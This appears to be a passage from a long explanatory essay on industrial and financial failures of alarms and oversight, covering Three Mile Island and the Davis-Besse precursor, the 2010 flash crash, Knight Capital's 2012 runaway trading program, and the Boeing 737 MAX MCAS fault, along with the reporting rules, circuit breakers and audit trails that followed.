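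The computer printer that listed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind, and at one point it jammed. If 40 alarms arrived each minute and the printer typed 15, for example, 1,500 would be waiting after an hour, and the latest would take another 100 minutes to appear. The operators needed the list that morning, although even a late one would have been useful to an investigator the next day.

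This was an alarm flood, which is when more alarms arrive in a short time than the people receiving them can understand and act on. Most of the alarms were correct. When a reactor and turbine shut down, dozens of pressures, flows and temperatures leave their normal range, and each can set off its own alarm. Nearly all of these alarms also sound in a harmless shutdown, so they did not help the operators tell whether there was a leak.

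Some signals pointed to a leak. Eleven minutes in, an alarm showed high water in the sump under the containment building. The temperature and pressure in the building rose, and the operators turned on fans and cooling equipment without asking where the heat came from. The pipe leading away from the relief valve was also too hot. One procedure told operators to close the block valve if that pipe reached 54°C, but the relief valve had been leaking slightly for some time and the pipe normally read about 92°C. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled a reading of around 110°C and put it down to leftover heat from the relief valve's brief opening. Recorded data show that the pipe reached 141°C.

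Bayes' rule, which the Chilean filter also used, shows how this makes an alarm less useful. Suppose a stuck valve always drives the pipe above its limit, and a slightly leaky valve does so on nine days out of ten. A reading above the limit then multiplies the odds that the valve is stuck by 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If the pipe exceeded its limit on only one ordinary day in a hundred, the same reading would multiply the odds by 100. Metropolitan Edison, the plant's owner, had made a good alarm nearly worthless by running the plant with a leaking valve. An inspector who compared the pipe's log with the procedure on any day in the previous months would have found the problem.

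The flood of alarms explains the confusion of the first few minutes better than it explains the events of the next two hours. Zewe saw the pipe temperature and had an explanation for it. Fewer alarms would have given the crew more time to think, but they would still have had a misleading indicator light and the wrong training.

### Limits on the alarm rate

Industries that run large automatic plants were slow to set figures for how many alarms a person can handle. In 1994, two operators at an oil refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published its guide EEMUA 191 in 1999, and the International Society of Automation published a standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009. Under their similar benchmarks, an average of one alarm every ten minutes for each operator is likely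 to be acceptable, and two every ten minutes is about the most one person can manage. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

These figures make sense if an alarm requires work. An operator who needs five minutes to notice an alarm, find out what it means and respond can deal with two in ten minutes. ISA-18.2 therefore reserves the word "alarm" for a signal that needs a timely response, and the plant's engineers should write down the response. Other signals go into a log. The engineers can also program the system to hold back alarms that always follow a shutdown.

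However, a plant can meet a limit on its alarm rate by removing the wrong alarms. The sump alarm at TMI-2 was one of more than a hundred, and an engineer cutting the list to ten would have had to know in advance to keep it. After the accident, American reactors got an instrument that shows how far the coolant is from boiling and a direct indication of the relief valve's position. These changes addressed the crew's mistake, which no limit on the number of alarms would have done.

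### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, a new reactor in Ohio from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The feedwater failed, and the relief valve opened and stayed open because a relay was missing from its control circuit. The pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The operators saw the pressurizer level rise and stopped the injection. Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the event started almost exactly like the one at TMI-2. His crew worked out what was wrong after about 20 minutes and closed the block valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% power, so the core produced little heat and was not damaged.

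Davis-Besse was a precursor, an earlier and less harmful event with the same mechanism as a later accident. The NRC later classified it as one, noting that core damage would have required a further error, a failure to close the block valve. Analysts measure a precursor by the chance that it would have led to core damage. Suppose a relief valve sticks open once in 50 openings, and crews then fail to save the core one time in ten. Each opening carries a one in 500 risk of core damage, but once the valve has stuck, the risk rises to one in ten because the crew's response is the only safeguard left. The precursor is measured by that higher risk even if the crew saves the core.

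Several people at Babcock & Wilcox understood this. On 1 November 1977 Joseph Kelly, an engineer, wrote a memo suggesting that the company give its customers guidance on when to stop injection. Devanney recounts in *A Little Background* that the department responsible for training and procedures turned him down. Frank Walters of that department replied that the operators had done the right thing.

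Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, took up the matter in a stronger memo on 9 February 1978. In *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, Dunn (1978) called it "mandatory" to keep the full injection flow going until it could offset the reactor's heat. He warned that the Davis-Besse error could well have uncovered the core if the reactor had been at full power. He proposed letting operators stop the pumps only when the coolant was safely below its boiling point.

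The training department still worried about filling the pressurizer. In August 1978 its manager, Donald Hallman, asked another group in the company to settle the question, but the group had not done so when TMI-2 failed seven months later. The disagreement between the engineers was reasonable, but they had no deadline for resolving it and did not have to report it to their superiors. Beer's escalation clock was meant for this kind of delay, though in Chile it applied to production figures rather than memos.

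Warnings outside the company were no more effective. The Kemeny Commission counted nine earlier times that relief valves had stuck open at Babcock & Wilcox plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent over a year raising concerns about Davis-Besse within the agency, and reached two of its commissioners six days before the accident. At TMI-2 itself, water had leaked at least twice before into the air lines that controlled some valves, the same fault that probably stopped the feedwater pumps on the day of the accident.

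We should allow for hindsight, since a manufacturer's engineers write many memos about things that might go wrong, and we read Dunn's because his fear came true. But his memo concerned an error that real operators had just made, and the remedy would have needed only a letter to a handful of customers. The NRC thought the matter serious enough to investigate in late 1979 whether the company had broken the rule on reporting defects. The NRC's *Babcock & Wilcox NPGD/Possible Violation of 10 CFR Part 21* covers that investigation.

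### Sharing experience and reporting events

Davis-Besse had filed a written event report with the NRC by 7 October 1977, two weeks after its valve stuck. But nobody in the industry had the job of reading such reports, identifying those that mattered elsewhere and making sure that other plants acted. In 1979 the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to do this. It analyses events across the industry and sends out recommendations, and its visiting teams check whether plants have carried them out. The NRC set up an office for the same purpose. Its first director, Carlyle Michelson, had warned about misleading pressurizer levels before the accident, when he was an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority.

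In 1983 the NRC also separated urgent notification from later explanation, in two adjoining rules. The first, 10 CFR 50.72, appears in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, as *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (2026). A plant must telephone the NRC within one hour of declaring an emergency. It has four hours to report some lesser events, including any in which emergency cooling water enters the reactor or should have, and eight hours for others, such as serious damage to a safety barrier. It must also pass on at once any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", so an operator need not diagnose a problem before calling.

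Under the second rule, 10 CFR 50.73, the plant must send a written report within 60 days of discovering an event (eCFR, *Licensee event report system*). The report must cover causes and corrective actions and mention similar earlier events at the same plant. A report on TMI-2 under this rule could have omitted Davis-Besse, so comparison between plants still depends on INPO and the NRC.

The telephone rule would have been too slow to save the core. At TMI-2 the first call to the NRC's regional office reached an answering service, and the agency learned of the accident at 7:45, three and three-quarter hours after it began. Managers had declared an emergency only shortly before seven, so notice at 7:45 would have met today's one-hour limit. The four-hour limit for reporting emergency cooling would not have expired until just after eight. The rule does require a call "as soon as practical", but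 a crew that thinks it is handling a routine shutdown has little reason to hurry. The rule is useful for getting help to a crew that already knows the plant is in trouble.

In August 2018 the nuclear industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to remove all non-emergency notifications, according to Nuclear News' *NRC to consider eliminating nonemergency notification requirements* (2021). NRC staff warned that dropping some of them could "unacceptably degrade" the agency's awareness of significant events. The NRC's *50.72 Proposed Rule*, a staff summary, listed the report on emergency cooling among those to eliminate but kept the one on automatic reactor shutdowns. Under that proposal, a repeat of TMI-2 would still have led to a call within four hours, but the call would have been triggered by the shutdown, which is less informative than the use of emergency cooling.

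The NRC has since included this plan in a wider overhaul of reactor rules, which it proposed in September 2026. The overhaul would update the non-emergency reports and reduce routine paperwork, according to Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). In July, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 31 March 2027 as the expected date for the final rule. The version of 50.72 in force that month dated from 2023.

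The NRC has already cut its inspections, which let it observe operations directly. ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that the staff proposed reducing annual inspection hours from 2,018 to 1,245, and Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that the commissioners approved a reduction of about 38%. The law firm correctly notes that American reactors perform well and that INPO oversees them too, but good indicators are weak grounds for inspecting less often. Davis-Besse's performance indicators stayed good while acid ate a hole through the steel lid of its reactor vessel. When workers found the hole in 2002, only a thin inner lining was left to hold the pressure.

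### Do such accidents have a root cause?

The Kemeny Commission blamed "people-related problems" (*Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, Physics Today), by which it meant the managers, the manufacturer and the NRC as well as the operators. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the accident for the Commission, thought looking for the main culprit was a mistake. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that accidents like this one have no single root cause and that some plants will always have them.

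Repeatedly asking why the core melted can lead to several different root causes. The core melted because the operators cut the injection, as they had been trained to do, and nobody had corrected that training after Davis-Besse. It also melted because the valve stuck open and the light did not show this. The event would have been minor if the valve had closed, if someone had shut the block valve early, or if the pumps had stayed on. Which cause an investigator treats as the root depends mostly on what the investigator is in a position to change.

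Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of the plant, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means that events follow each other quickly, leaving little time to reconsider. When a plant has both, small failures will sometimes combine faster than anyone can understand them. Adding safety devices, such as the relief valve at Three Mile Island, may not help, because each is one more part that can interact with the rest.

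Hidden connections also make the risk look smaller than it is. Suppose an analyst estimates that a crew will wrongly cut the injection one time in ten, and will fail to close the block valve one time in ten. If the errors are independent, both happen one time in a hundred. But at TMI-2, both followed from the belief that the relief valve was shut. If crews form that belief one time in ten and it leads to both errors, both happen one time in ten.

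Perrow also thought that no organisation could meet the demands of both complexity and tight coupling. Complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, found organisations that seemed to manage both. On the aircraft carriers they studied, strict hierarchy governed routine work, but when the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. This is good evidence that an organisation can sometimes meet both demands, although a carrier crew can wave off an aircraft and let it try again, an option that the operators of a reactor losing coolant do not have.

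Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised both sides in a 2009 paper with three colleagues. She agrees with Perrow that searching for one root cause is misleading, but objects to treating complexity and coupling as fixed features of an industry, because designers choose them. She also distinguishes reliability from safety. At TMI-2, the problem was that the crew reliably did what it had learned to do. She proposes asking what each level, from the control room to the regulator, was supposed to keep within limits and why its information or instructions failed. This seems the most useful approach for an auditor because it can lead to several repairs.

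It is harder to tell whether such accidents are inevitable. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, which is encouraging, but if meltdowns happened at random once every 16 years on average, a 47-year gap would still occur about one time in twenty. Perrow's claim that the risk can never reach zero is compatible with any accident record.

Perrow's main example, Three Mile Island, supports him less well than his general argument does. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because management had received warnings and failed to act on them. Normal accidents are supposed to arise from combinations of failures that nobody could foresee, but Dunn had described this combination in writing 13 months before the accident.

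## Automated trading: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital in 2012

The operators at Three Mile Island had about 100 minutes in which closing one valve would probably have saved the core. Trading programs can do serious damage in less time. On 6 May 2010, in the "flash crash", American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Prices began to recover just after an automatic five-second trading pause. On 1 August 2012 the brokerage firm Knight Capital ran a faulty program for 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The firm had no automatic stop for the program, and its staff tried to repair it while it was still trading.

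### Five seconds in the flash crash

The flash crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or $55,000 when the index is at 1,100. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis as a hedge, because the sale makes a profit if share prices fall.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the day in a joint report. At 2:32 in the afternoon, with markets already nervous about European government debt, one investor began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The regulators did not name the seller, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), it was widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas. The seller's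 program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so after a minute in which 20,000 contracts changed hands, it would sell 1,800.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts and soon sold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and together kept about 200. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that Gary Gensler, then the CFTC's chairman, called this "hot potato volume". The resales raised the volume, so the program sold faster even though few buyers wanted to hold what it was selling.

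The E-mini's price fell more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28, computers at CME Group, the exchange where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. According to CME Group's testimony that month, buyers were offering 1,056.50 when trading resumed, and the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes, a gain of nearly 4%.

The pause guarded against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a set level. Suppose the price falls to 1,060 and sets off some of these orders. Their sales push it to 1,057, which sets off more, and so on. CME's system paused the market when the next batch would have moved the price too far at once. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a similar pause, in which traders can still enter, change and cancel orders for a few seconds, but the computers don't match them. This gives buyers time to notice the low price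 and place bids. The system can act without identifying whether a hedge, a panic or a typing error caused the fall.

The pause probably helped, because the recovery followed so quickly, but this can't be tested. Individual shares had no common pause, so they offer a rough comparison. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had set their programs to stop when prices moved abnormally, and others chose to withdraw. This protected each firm but left the market short of buyers. Some orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder bids of a cent, which nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, many of them after the E-mini had begun to recover.

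The two kinds of stop had different effects because CME's pause stopped both buyers and sellers, whereas the firms' separate stops removed mainly one side of the market. CME Group (2010) drew a similar lesson in its reply to the joint report and urged regulators to require brief pauses and uniform price limits across all markets.

### The dispute over the cause

The regulators published preliminary findings 12 days after the crash. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the full explanation followed on 30 September, 147 days after the five-second trading pause.

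CME objected to the prominence the report gave to the sale of 75,000 contracts. It said the sale was a genuine hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume of 5.7 million contracts and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running. Waddell & Reed had made much the same defence in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, adding that the market normally absorbed trades of that size easily.

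These percentages are weak evidence. The program was set to keep its trades to about 9% of the volume, so its share would have looked the same in a calm market as in a collapsing one. Volume also counts the same contract each time it changes hands. If a seller sells 100 contracts and traders then resell them ten times, the volume is 1,100 contracts, but someone still has to keep the original 100.

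The timing is better evidence that heavy selling by this program was not enough on its own to make the market fall. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, while the price was rising. Its selling mattered at 2:41 because buyers had become scarce. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the trading accounts and classed only 16 of them as high-frequency traders. In their analysis, these traders did not start the crash but made it worse. In the statement *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Chilton also concluded that there was "no one culprit".

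In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing. Spoofing means placing large orders to move the price, then cancelling them before they can trade. The joint report had not mentioned Sarao, but the CFTC alleged that his orders had pushed the E-mini down for more than two hours before the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing, although how much he contributed to that day's fall is still disputed. If the exchange had needed to establish the cause before pausing the market, it would have waited for years.

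### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the exchanges. To buy 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. The SEC describes the program's failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which is part of a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

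SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, with a counter that stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. Knight later moved that counter elsewhere in the program without retesting Power Peg. In 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A "yes" switched on the new code on servers that had it, but on a server with only the old code it still switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

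| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves it on its servers. |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter. |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs the new code on seven of the eight SMARS servers and misses the eighth. Nobody checks the work. |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends the first of 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". |
| 9:30 | The market opens. The eighth server begins sending child orders without end. Senior staff see a large position building up. |
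| 9:30 to about 10:15 | Staff look for the cause while SMARS keeps trading. In one attempt at a repair, they remove the new code from the seven correct servers. |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders. |

In those 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to about 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

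The emails had given Knight 89 minutes' notice. They arrived at about one a minute and all pointed to a function that nobody was supposed to be using, so Knight did not have an alarm flood like the one at Three Mile Island. Knight had not designed the messages as alarms, and the people who received them generally did not read them. A rule as simple as "if SMARS reports an error before the opening, keep it disconnected" would have been enough.

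After the market opened, Knight relied on staff watching a screen called PMON. It showed the firm's positions but not their limits, so staff had to know the limits by heart, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Most of the unwanted shares went into a holding account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to the program sending the orders. Knight's combined position reached $6.65 billion. If it grew steadily, it grew by about $2.5 million a second and passed the $2 million limit within the first second.

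A limit that tight might have stopped Knight's normal business, but a much looser one would still have helped. At the same pace, an automatic stop when the whole firm's position reached $200 million would have triggered after 81 seconds. The loss would have been about $14 million if it had been proportional to the position. Knight knew how to build such a stop, since one of its trading groups had some strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit.

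### Stopping and repairing

The eighth server was failing because it did not have the new code, which was working on the other seven. Once staff removed the code from those seven, orders carrying the flag set off Power Peg there as well. Removing it was a reasonable guess, because the trouble began on the day Knight first used the code and undoing the latest change is a common way to fix software.

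If the flagged orders were spread evenly, one in eight had been going wrong before this repair and all of them went wrong after it, so the loss would have grown eight times as fast. If the staff had been 80% sure that the new code was to blame, removing it would have had an 80% chance of ending the loss and a 20% chance of multiplying its rate by eight. The expected rate of loss would have been 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 times the existing rate. The staff would have needed to be more than 87.5% sure for the repair to be better than doing nothing.

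Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the new orders under either theory. Like the boiler's cut-off, it required no diagnosis. A repair takes longer because the staff must first find out which part has failed and how the change will affect the rest, and a wrong guess can spread the fault. Once the program is disconnected, they can test guesses without losing money each time they are wrong.

Stopping also has drawbacks. Knight's customers would have had to send their orders elsewhere, and Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought. Such drawbacks may explain why staff hesitate, which is a good reason to decide in advance when to stop. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for such an incident and criticised it for giving technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

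An audit could have prevented the failure. A second technician comparing the eight servers would have found the missing code in minutes. Knight did review its controls, but its first assessment mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, which could not reveal missing controls. The staff did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

Knight had also had an earlier incident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices on a Monday morning and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added a check of the test data to a checklist, but did not consider more broadly how to stop any of its systems from sending bad orders. The trigger in 2012 was different, but Knight still had no control that could block bad orders regardless of their source.

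### Price bands, halts and limits

Within weeks of the flash crash, exchanges proposed pausing trading in certain shares if their price moved 10% or more in five minutes, Compliance Week reported. Price bands replaced these pauses from 2013. The table compares the main tools now in use.

| Tool | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | A share's price reaches a limit, usually 5% from its average over the last five minutes for large companies | Blocks trades outside the band. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, a five-minute pause follows. |
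| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | Stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. |
| Pre-trade limit | An order looks wrong or would take a firm past its capital limit | Blocks the order before it reaches an exchange. |
| Kill switch | A firm or an exchange decides to cut off a trader, or the trader passes a preset limit | Cancels the trader's waiting orders and blocks new ones. |
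| Consolidated Audit Trail | None, since it records every order | Lets regulators reconstruct events afterwards. |

Price bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010. If a share has averaged $40 over the last five minutes, nobody can sell it below $38. The 15 seconds before a trading pause resemble Beer's escalation clock because they give traders time to correct the price before the exchange steps in.

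The market-wide rule in force in 2010 halted trading only if the Dow Jones index fell by at least 10%, so the flash crash did not trigger it. The S&P 500 was about 8.6% below the previous close at its lowest that day, which would have been enough to trigger the first halt under today's rule. The current rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group, which reviewed these market-wide circuit breakers for the exchanges, concluded that they had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

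Trading halts worked less well in China in January 2016, when the rules paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices reached the second threshold within minutes of trading resuming, probably in part because investors rushed to sell before the market closed. The regulator suspended the scheme that day. A pause helps if buyers return during it, but the prospect of a closure gives investors a reason to sell immediately.

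None of the price-based tools would have reliably protected against Knight's error. The SEC linked Knight's trading to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks, and in many of the others a price alarm would probably have had little to detect. The bands also move with the average price, so a price can drift slowly without triggering them. A limit on the firm's total exposure is better suited to this failure because small errors across many stocks all count towards it.

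The SEC had adopted such a requirement in November 2010, and it applied to Knight well before August 2012. This market access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset capital limits, review their controls regularly and have the chief executive certify them each year. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply, but not that it complied. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013), which was less than 3% of its loss from the error. After the failure, exchanges began to offer kill switches, so stopping the trading no longer depends entirely on the firm that has lost control of it.

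### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Regulators used to explain a crash by merging records from many exchanges and brokers. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this process cumbersome and prone to error. The SEC proposed a single record, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), 20 days after the flash crash. It adopted the rule for the CAT in July 2012, but the exchanges did not report the system fully implemented until July 2024.

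Brokers and exchanges report each step in the life of an order, and the CAT links the steps. Firms have until the next morning to report, so the CAT cannot help stop a crash. It is better protected against false reports than Chile's telex figures were, because a broker's record of sending an order should match the exchange's record of receiving it.

The links depend on accurate clocks. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC's latest proposal would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. If one clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and another 50 milliseconds slow, investigators cannot be sure of the order of two events less than 100 milliseconds apart. Knight made about 150 trades every 100 milliseconds.

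The CAT also has gaps. It covers shares and listed options, according to the trade association SIFMA (2026), but the E-mini is a futures contract, so investigators of another flash crash would still have to get the futures data separately. In Knight's case, the CAT could have shown 212 orders turning into millions, but someone would still have had to examine Knight's computers to find that the eighth server was missing code.

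The main complaint about the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) has been its cost. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would take about $55.8 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* reports that more than $500 million has already been spent on building it. Much of the overrun comes from the growth of trading. The plan was based on 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion in 2024. The 2025 budget works out at roughly $1.60 per million records, compared with the expected $3.80 or so, but firms have to pay the total cost.

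Who should pay has also been disputed. The large trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group challenged the funding plan, and a federal court invalidated it in July 2025 but delayed the effect of its ruling, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reported. SIFMA's *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames the overruns on flaws in funding and governance. The exchanges run the system jointly and can pass part of the cost on to brokers, so they have less reason to economise.

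Privacy campaigners and parts of the industry also object to a single database that holds every investor's trades. The head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", according to Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. The SEC has responded by removing names, addresses and other personal details. This reduces what a thief could steal, but regulators must now use older systems to find out who was behind an order.

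Some of the savings also weaken the audit. According to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026), the SEC in March 2026 allowed the exchanges to delete data more than three years old and relaxed the processing deadlines, among other changes that save $50–70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The 2026 budget is about $156 million. The relaxed deadlines do little harm because nobody uses the CAT to stop trading. Deleting data is riskier because cases can take years to bring, and the charges against Sarao came nearly five years after the flash crash. Investigators would keep the records of such a famous day, but they may not know which ordinary days they will need.

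On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself, funded by Congress instead of by industry fees. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same data as now. Nasdaq, Citadel and SIFMA had all supported public funding. The change would end the exchanges' control of a record that regulators use partly to oversee them, but the audit would then depend on Congress's annual budget. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. For now, the exchanges run the system, and a filing in the Federal Register (2026) sets out the fee that brokers pay for it until the end of December.

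## The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes, 2018–19

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, studied a fault in the Boeing 737 MAX between the aircraft's two fatal crashes, whereas nobody had examined Knight Capital's eighth server before it failed. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Within weeks, the FAA estimated how many more crashes the fault would cause if nobody repaired it, but let the aircraft keep flying. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. The same software contributed to both crashes.

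### How one sensor could push the nose down

A wing loses lift, or stalls, if it meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose further up when this angle was already high. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moves the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Boeing's slides from November 2018, which the House Transportation Committee (2020) printed in a hearing record, describe the sequence:

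1. When a pilot is flying by hand with the wing flaps up, MCAS reads one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.
2. If the reading is too high, MCAS turns the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees. This takes about nine seconds.
3. If the pilot presses the electric trim switch, which also moves the stabiliser, MCAS stops and resets.
4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switch, MCAS starts again if the reading is still high.

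With a working sensor, the reading falls as the nose drops, and MCAS stops. A faulty sensor can keep giving a high reading however far the nose drops, so MCAS can keep activating. The 2.5-degree limit on stabiliser movement applied to each activation, not to the total. If a pilot reversed only 2 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 2.5 degrees out of place after five activations. Boeing warned in its slides that repeated activations could overpower the control column.

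Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS. The pilots had to hold the nose up with the trim switch, flip two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. This was the existing procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", one that moves without a command. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had left it out of their manual with the FAA's approval.

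### The disagreement alert

Comparing the two sensors would have shown that something was wrong. Boeing had intended every MAX to display the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the sensors differed, but the display software enabled the message only on aircraft with an optional gauge. Most airlines had not bought the gauge, so the message did not work on most of the fleet. Boeing's engineers found the mistake in 2017, and the company postponed the fix until a later software update. The FAA learned of the mistake only after the Lion Air crash.

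The message would not have stopped MCAS, and it might not have helped the pilots much either, because they could have missed it among the other warnings. John Cox, a former airline captain, told the committee that a bad sensor set off about seven warnings at once, including the stick shaker, which noisily vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

The "AOA DISAGREE" alert would probably have been more useful on the ground. The Lion Air aircraft had shown speed and altitude faults for days, and according to the Aviation Safety Network, engineers replaced an angle-of-attack sensor shortly before its second-to-last flight. The replacement was also faulty. If the alert had appeared on that flight, the crew could have written it in the log, and the mechanics would have known which part to check.

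### What investigators knew by the end of November

That next flight, on 28 October, had the same faults, and its crew landed safely after using the cutout switches. It was a precursor to the crash, as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse was to Three Mile Island, but there was only a night to learn from it. The captain's log entry listed speed and altitude warnings but left out the stick shaker and the cutout switches. KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the entry was incomplete and nobody repaired the fault.

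The flight recorder showed that the pilots of flight 610 had countered MCAS more than 20 times. They kept the aircraft under control for about ten minutes before the final dive, Fortune (2018) reported. Roger Cox, a retired American crash investigator, wanted to know why the previous crew had coped when flight 610's had not. KNKT's preliminary report of late November did not explain the difference. Divers had not yet found the cockpit voice recorder, and the report contained no analysis, as a staff memo for the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) noted.

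On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that warned that one bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and told crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure. FAA staff had named MCAS in a draft but removed the name because they thought an unfamiliar term might lead pilots to troubleshoot the software instead of using the stabiliser cutout switches.

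This is a reasonable argument for a fallback action, but the crew still had to recognise when to use it. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, objected that an MCAS failure looked quite different from the runaway stabiliser pilots had practised, because MCAS stopped and restarted while a classic runaway is continuous. She also objected that the directive's long list of symptoms did not single out an MCAS failure. Three days after the directive, under pressure from airlines, Boeing sent them a description of MCAS.

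### The estimate of December 2018

The FAA then calculated the remaining risk with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which it uses to estimate the danger from safety problems found in aircraft already in service. According to the US National Academies, an accident, a badly made part or an unusual maintenance finding can prompt a TARAM analysis. In essence, the analyst multiplies how often the fault is expected to occur by the chance that it ends in a crash, and then by the number of people a crash would kill.

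In an analysis dated 3 December, the FAA projected that even with the directive in force, a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people, if Boeing never changed MCAS, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff. The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

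The committee's staff gave the fleet's life as 30 years, which works out to about one crash every two years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gave 15.4 crashes over about 45 years, or one every three years. The FAA expected Boeing's repair by July 2019, seven months away. At those rates, the fleet would average 0.2 to 0.3 crashes in that time, which sounds like ample reason to ground it.

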